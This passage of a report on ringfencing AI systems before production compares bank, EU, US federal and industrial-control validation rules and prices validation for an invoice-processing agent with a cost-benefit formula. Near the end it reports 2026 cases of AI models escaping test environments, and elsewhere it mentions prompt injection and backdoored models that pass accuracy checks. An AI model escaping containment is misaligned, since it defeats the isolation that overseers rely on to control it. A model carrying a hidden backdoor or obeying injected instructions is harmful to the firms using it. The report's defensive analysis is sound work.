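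The waiver for critical operations conflicts with the idea of ringfencing. The more an agency depends on a system, the more easily it can argue that pausing to test the system would be an unacceptable obstacle, but a failure would also do more harm. A narrower exception would let the agency skip a test only if it limited what the system could do in the meantime, as US bank regulators suggest for models that banks need urgently.

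M-25-21 is also mostly about whether AI works and treats people properly. Security is covered by the separate authorisation described in the previous section, which is the stronger barrier and applies to systems whether or not they are high-impact. However, the authorisation process predates AI agents, and an official could approve a system after a thorough check of passwords and servers even if no one had tried a prompt injection.

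### Industrial control: keep the connection one-way

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as valves, turbines and production lines. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from several other countries published voluntary joint principles for using AI with operational technology.

The agencies advise operators to consider first whether AI is the right tool, and to test it thoroughly outside live control systems before using it in them. They want people to stay responsible for decisions that affect safety, and the plant to be able to keep running safely when the AI fails. They think language models in particular should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments.

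Regulators go further than ringfencing and suggest sending the necessary data out of the control network, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into it. At a chemical plant, for example, sensors could send pump temperature and vibration readings to a model on a separate network. The model would predict failures and warn an engineer, who would decide whether to stop the pump. An attacker who took over the model could send false warnings or suppress real ones, but couldn't operate the pump.

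This separation is permanent. The plant keeps the connection one-way even after the model has passed its tests, in case the tests missed something. The joint guidance on agents that some of the same agencies issued in May 2026 is similarly cautious. Permanent separation seems the better rule for a process that can explode. Engineers already keep emergency shutdown systems apart from ordinary controls for the same reason, however well the ordinary controls have performed.

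### The five compared

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be shown | Who checks | What is allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model guidance, US and UK (not law) | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets; UK firms with approved capital models | The model performs as expected and its limits are known | People independent enough to challenge the developers | US: early use with limits or closer monitoring. UK: temporary exceptions agreed by senior management |
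| DORA (law) | Most EU financial firms | Systems work as intended and withstand regular security tests | Independent testers, inside or outside the firm; supervisors oversee | Work in a separate environment; brief, approved tests in production |
| AI Act (law; high-risk duties from December 2027) | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and human oversight, among others | Usually the provider; outside bodies in some cases | Supervised real-world tests, normally for up to six months |
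| M-25-21 (binds agencies) | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | Expected real-world results, benefits, and a plan for the risks | The agency, including a reviewer who didn't develop the system | Small certified pilots; use under a written waiver |
| Principles for operational technology (not law) | Operators of industrial equipment | Safe and secure behaviour in tests away from live controls | The operator | Advice to staff, with no standing connection into the control network |

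An EU bank that scores loan applicants with AI already has to follow DORA, and from December 2027 the system's provider will have duties under the AI Act. If the bank built the system itself, it will have to follow both. The provider's assessment covers the product as sold, so it doesn't show that the bank has connected the system securely to its customer records. The bank has to test that connection under DORA.

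### When "validated" doesn't mean secure

A bank's model validators mainly check whether a model's predictions are right. They might compare 50,000 past predictions with what borrowers repaid and still pass a credit model that contains a backdoor, because none of those cases triggered it.

The same gap can exist under the AI Act and M-25-21, where security is one item among several. A hiring tool might treat applicants fairly and explain its scores well, yet follow a hidden instruction in a CV. A system that resists every attack may still reject good applicants because its training data was poor, and penetration testing would not reveal that problem.

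When a supplier describes a system as "validated" or "compliant", the manufacturer should ask which rule the supplier means, which failures the testers tried to cause, and whether anyone attacked the system. If the supplier can provide only accuracy figures, the manufacturer should keep the system ringfenced and run its own attacks on it.

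## What ringfencing costs and when it is worth it

The manufacturer is legally free to connect its invoice agent tomorrow, so it needs a business reason to spend months testing first. Ringfencing has five costs: building the environment, testers' time, the benefits the company misses while it waits, weaker performance from an agent with restricted data and tools, and repeated testing. The last three mostly don't appear in a budget, unlike the first two, but they can be larger.

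### The environment and the testers

An isolated environment consists mainly of ordinary parts, such as virtual machines, test accounts and copied databases, and it slows the agent only a little. Simulated services cost more because programmers have to write software that behaves like the real service. The simulations that AI developers buy to train their agents give a rough idea of the price. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that a simulated website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A simulated payment queue should cost less because it has no screens or buttons to imitate, but the manufacturer also has to mask three months of emails.

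Testers' time is harder to price. The prizes in the 2025 red-teaming competition described earlier came to roughly ten cents an attempt, or $2.80 for each attack that worked. No company could hire testers at that rate. Entrants presumably took part for the challenge as well as the money, and the figure excludes the cost of the organisers' staff, so the manufacturer will have to ask security firms for quotes. Suppose it budgets $20,000 for the environment, $25,000 for testers and $15,000 for repairs, for a total of $60,000.

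### How long projects wait

The most detailed figures on delay come from an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. The security company Protegrity published the results. *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects before production at 82.9% of the organisations. More than two thirds of the delayed projects stalled for at least a month, and nearly 30% for four months or longer.

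The 82.9% would include an organisation with one late project out of thirty, so it doesn't show that reviews delay most projects. The delays also include time when nobody was testing anything. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays* surveyed 200 security and technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees and found that a single network or firewall change for an AI project took eight days on average, mainly because of compliance approvals and the need to coordinate several teams. A technician can usually add an address to an allowlist in minutes, so most of those eight days were probably spent waiting, which doesn't make the system safer.

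A third survey shows that the share of projects delayed by security concerns depends heavily on what counts as a delay. A market research firm surveyed respondents for the security company Apono in December 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK, and 98% said security and data concerns had affected their agent projects. However, 77% reported only moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny, while 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope.

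Protegrity, NetFoundry and Apono all sell security products, so they have an interest in making existing reviews look slow. NetFoundry presents its own products as the solution to the delays it measured. The manufacturer would learn more from its own records of how long its last few software projects waited for approval.

### Weaker performance and repeated tests

A company can also avoid a long review by giving the AI system less to do. EMA's *The State of AI Friction* reports that 81.6% of surveyed organisations had "at least occasionally" deployed AI in a reduced form because of security concerns, for example with less autonomy or less data.

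Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports similar caution in a study of 500 companies by HfS Research and Infosys, which sells IT services. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. HfS and Infosys see this as a failure to use the agents' potential. Some companies may be losing very little, though, since matching an invoice to a purchase order is a fairly simple task. Stricter designs can limit agents' usefulness more, as CaMeL's lower task completion showed.

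Repeated testing adds to the cost of ringfencing for as long as the system is in use. NetFoundry points out that each new model, agent or data source can start another round of approvals. If the manufacturer makes six changes a year and each waits eight days for approval, the delays total 48 days a year. The old version usually keeps working in the meantime, so the company just gets the improvement later. But if a supplier retires the old model before its replacement is approved, clerks have to process every invoice by hand until it is.

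### A formula for the decision

The manufacturer can compare the cost of validation with the losses it should prevent:

Net value = p0·L·H − p1·L·(H − T) − C − b·T

This is the value of validating the agent first, compared with connecting it to production at once. The figures for the invoice agent are invented:

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| p0 | Yearly chance of a serious loss without validation | 10% |
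| p1 | Yearly chance of a serious loss after validation | 3% |
| L | Size of the loss | $3 million |
| H | Years until the company expects to replace the agent | 2 |
| T | Delay, in years | 0.25 (three months) |
| C | Cost of validation | $60,000 |
| b | Yearly benefit of using the agent | $480,000 |

If the manufacturer connects the agent at once, its expected loss over two years is 10% × $3 million × 2, or $600,000. If it validates the agent first, it uses the agent for only 1.75 years, at a lower risk, so the expected loss is 3% × $3 million × 1.75, or $157,500. Validation also costs $60,000, and the manufacturer forgoes $120,000 in benefits during the three months it takes.

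$600,000 − $157,500 − $60,000 − $120,000 = $262,500

An expected loss is an average over many companies in the same position, and any one of them will probably lose nothing. If the chance of a serious loss is 10% a year, a manufacturer that skips validation has an 81% chance of avoiding one in both years, and its managers may then conclude that validation would have been a waste of money.

Each month of delay costs $40,000 in benefits but avoids $7,500 of expected loss, because an agent that isn't connected can't pay anyone. The gain from validation therefore shrinks by $32,500 a month and disappears after about 11 months. A project that stalls for four months, like the slower ones in EMA's survey, would still gain $230,000 from validation.

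| Change to the starting figures | Net value of validating first |
|---|---|
| None | $262,500 |
| Loss of $500,000 instead of $3 million | −$106,250 |
| Loss of about $1.22 million | $0 |
| Chance without validation of 5% instead of 10% | −$37,500 |
| Chance after validation of 8% instead of 3% | $0 |
| Yearly benefit of $200,000 instead of $480,000 | $332,500 |

With a loss of $500,000, the same ringfence costs more than it saves. The manufacturer could reduce the loss to that level by keeping a low payment cap and plenty of spare bearings, and might then reasonably choose a shorter, cheaper validation. But it would still have to test the cap, because its estimate of the loss would depend on the payment system enforcing the cap.

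### Which inputs are guesswork

The manufacturer can get a fair estimate of C from quotes and of T from past projects, and it can check T against its staged plan. The tests in the isolated environment come first. Shadow mode, read-only access and the 1,500 audits then take at least 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. An estimate of three months for T is realistic only because the agent already saves some work while clerks are approving its payments. In the formula, six weeks at half the benefit count as three weeks of delay.

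The benefit b is less certain, and the people who estimate it usually want the project to go ahead. Processing 200 invoices a day by hand takes 20 hours. At $40 an hour and 250 working days a year, that comes to $200,000, so more than half of the $480,000 has to come from other sources, such as discounts for paying early. *Position* (Singh, Bastos and Mulang', 2026) describes surveys from 2025 and 2026 in which most organisations had adopted AI but only a minority could show a measurable financial effect.

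The formula also leaves out the manufacturer's third option, which is not to use the agent at all. If the benefit is $200,000 a year, connecting the agent at once brings in $400,000 over two years but has an expected loss of $600,000, so the company would do better to keep its clerks. Validating the agent first gives a net benefit of $132,500, which makes it worth using.

For p0 and L, the best public reference is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US agency CISA paid for. The research firm used publicly reported security incidents to estimate that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one in the next year, and a manufacturer 11.2%. Those figures cover every system in the company, so 10% for the invoice agent alone assumes that connecting it without validation would nearly double the company's risk, which may be too high. But a company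 that pays a forged invoice may never report it publicly, so the study would miss some relevant losses.

The size of the loss depends heavily on whether the manufacturer uses the median or the mean. The Cyentia Institute gives a median loss of $466,700 for companies with annual revenue between $100 million and $1 billion, but 5% of their incidents cost more than $12.3 million. The formula needs the mean, because the company is also protecting itself against rare, very large losses. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for amounts with a few very large values, those two figures imply a mean of about $3.4 million. The same method gives $11 million for companies of all sizes, compared with the study's actual mean of $14 million, so the estimate is rough but plausible.

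Validating the invoice agent loses about $110,000 if L is the median loss, but gains about $320,000 if L is the mean. A finance director who is shown only the median would wrongly decide against validation.

The chance after validation, p1, is the least reliable estimate, because even a clean test doesn't show how many fraudsters will write to the company or what they will send. Instead of trying to estimate p1 precisely, the manufacturer can work out how high it could be before validation costs more than it saves. In this example, that break-even point is a yearly chance of 8%, compared with 10% without validation.

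### Two costs missing from the formula

The formula counts the agent's full benefit after the delay, but restrictions may lower that benefit permanently. Suppose the manufacturer lets the agent handle only typed PDFs, which reduces the agent's value by 10%. Over the remaining 1.75 years, the restriction costs $84,000, about as much as going two months without the agent.

The formula also includes the cost of validation only once. If the supplier replaces the model twice in two years and each round of tests costs $20,000, retesting adds $40,000. Together, the two costs reduce the gain from $262,500 to $138,500. Testing is still worthwhile, but the company can tolerate much less delay in approval.

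### The case for speed

Many employees won't wait for an approved tool, and an unapproved one has no ringfence. The formula assumes the company is safe during the delay because its agent isn't connected. If a clerk tired of waiting builds a private agent as dangerous as the untested one, it adds an expected loss of $75,000 over three months and reduces the gain to $63,500. A ban that staff ignore is worse than this, since the company also pays for the testing and doesn't know about the clerk's agent.

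Rivals may also gain during the delay. This matters little for invoice processing, because customers don't see who matches the invoices and b already includes the savings. It matters more for a lender whose competitor starts approving loans in minutes. Customers who leave during a three-month delay may not come back when it ends, so multiplying b by T would understate the loss. But the lender should ask for evidence that the competitor's system is winning customers, because few organisations can show a financial effect from AI.

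Delay is most dangerous when the AI system is itself a defence. AI is helping people find software flaws much faster than before, and attackers can use any flaw that a company hasn't fixed. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws, had passed 100,000. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to people searching for flaws with AI.

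Attackers can also move faster than a company's approval process. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat intelligence group found that monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025. One, in BeyondTrust software, had been discovered by an AI agent working by itself. A group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. The average firewall change in NetFoundry's survey would not have been finished by then.

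Yet people have found far more flaws than attackers have exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identifies 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws in the period. The number of flaws known to be exploited grew 10% from the previous six months, while the number published grew 45%, according to The Next Web. VulnCheck and Google count exploited flaws differently, so their totals aren't comparable, but both found that exploitation is rising. A company needs to fix the dangerous flaws quickly, and an AI system that helps identify them could be more useful than one that only finds more flaws.

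There is therefore a good argument for deploying defensive AI quickly, but much defensive work doesn't require access to production systems. A scanner can read a copy of the company's code and write a report for the programmers, so it can start inside the ringfence on its first day. A tool that installs patches by itself does need that access, and it can break every server it touches. Until the tool is validated, the company could have it prepare patches for an engineer to install.

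### The case for caution

The best-known figures on the cost of security failures come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). IBM sponsored and analysed the research, and it sells many of the products that do well in it, as Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out.

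IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about 21% of the 602 organisations it covered had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. Of the organisations that had such an incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, such as limits on who can use a model and what it can reach. Across all 602 organisations, 40% had access controls on their AI models and data. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million.

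If both percentages measure the same controls, about 10 of the 241 organisations with access controls had an AI incident, or 4%. Among the 361 without them, about 116 did, or 32%. This is a strong correlation, but it doesn't show that access controls prevented incidents. An organisation that limits what its AI can reach is probably careful in other ways too. One that has just had an AI incident is also more likely to describe its controls as inadequate, whatever they were like beforehand. Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the figures can't show how many avoided one.

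The study's cost figures suggest a smaller difference. Breaches at organisations that managed identities and access well cost $225,622 less than average, or about 4.5%. Emerging Europe notes that the study looks at each factor separately and doesn't establish causes. The sample also isn't random, and the researchers estimated the costs instead of taking them from financial records. So the manufacturer shouldn't use $225,622 in its formula as the return on an access-control project.

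In the study, 43% of organisations had security incidents involving unapproved AI tools, known as shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Each edition studies different organisations, which may explain part of the increase. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, $400,000 more than the overall average.

These figures show that unvetted AI is often involved in expensive breaches, but a slow or overly strict review may be one reason staff use it. Few organisations seem to look for it. In the same study, 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%, and the share with a strict approval process for AI fell from 45% to 38%. Red teaming rose slightly, from 22% to 25%.

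The breaches took an average of 247 days to identify and contain, whereas the manufacturer allows itself two days to stop the agent. The manufacturer should notice missing payments sooner than stolen data, though, because unpaid suppliers complain.

A stronger argument for caution is that a company can reverse a delay more easily than a launch. If the manufacturer waits a month and the agent turns out to be secure, it has lost $40,000 and can connect the agent the next day. If it connects the agent and a fraudster gets the supplier price list, it can't make the prices secret again. The formula counts a dollar of delay and a dollar of damage equally, so a company that couldn't survive the largest loss should give that loss extra weight.

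Removing an agent also gets harder the longer it runs. In its first week, clerks can go back to the old procedure. A year later, some of them have left, the treasurer relies on the agent's queue to forecast cash, and suppliers expect to be paid in three days. Suppose the agent has a one in five chance of being unfit for the job, and the tests would reveal this. If the company finds out only after a year, it spends $150,000 on temporary staff and rebuilding the forecasts. Testing first therefore saves another $30,000 on average, which the formula leaves out.

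Managers who depend on a system may also judge its test results less strictly, so it is easier to demand good evidence before anyone needs the system.

Security executives drew a broader warning from the 2026 cases where AI developers' models escaped from test environments. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, quotes Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv, who calls the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern" rather than a one-off flaw. The executives he interviewed work for companies that sell security services. They acknowledged that the models were in hacking tests unlike most business use, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. These incidents are a good reason to test whether a model can escape an isolated environment, but they are little help in estimating the yearly chance that an invoice agent pays the wrong account.

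### How to make ringfencing cheaper

A company can reuse much of what it pays for to ringfence its first AI system when it ringfences later ones. SemiAnalysis notes that AI developers buy each simulated website once and reuse it for later models. The manufacturer's purchasing agent reads the same kind of emails and uses the same supplier records as its invoice agent, so it could be tested with the same masked copies and much of the same attack collection. If this saves the $20,000 cost of the environment and a month of delay on a project with similar figures, the second validation is worth $52,500 more than the first. The manufacturer has to keep the copies up to date, or the second agent will pass tests on records that no longer resemble the live ones.

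The company can shorten the wait without shortening the tests or weakening the evidence they produce. It could approve a standard environment once, including its single outside connection to the model supplier, and let any project use it without a new firewall request. It could also book the testers before the programmers finish the agent. Under the invoice agent's figures, each week saved is worth about $7,500.

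Matching the isolation to the risk saves even more. Validation can't prevent more than the expected loss, p0·L·H, so the company shouldn't spend more than that on testing and delay combined. For a drafting assistant with a 10% yearly chance of an embarrassing mistake that costs $20,000, the limit over two years is $4,000, and a separate environment would cost several times that. For the invoice agent, the limit is $600,000.

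A ringfenced agent can also earn money. The manufacturer could give it a copy of last year's 50,000 invoices and ask it to look for any the company paid twice. A clerk would check each suspected double payment in the live records before asking the supplier for a refund. If the agent finds 40 double payments averaging $1,000, and the suppliers return the money, the $40,000 covers a month of the benefits the company is forgoing. The testers would also see how the agent handles a year of real invoices, including crumpled and misspelt ones.

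This work is safe only if a person checks the agent's findings against other records. If the clerk starts sending refund requests without checking them, the agent is in effect writing to suppliers in the company's name before anyone has validated it to do so.
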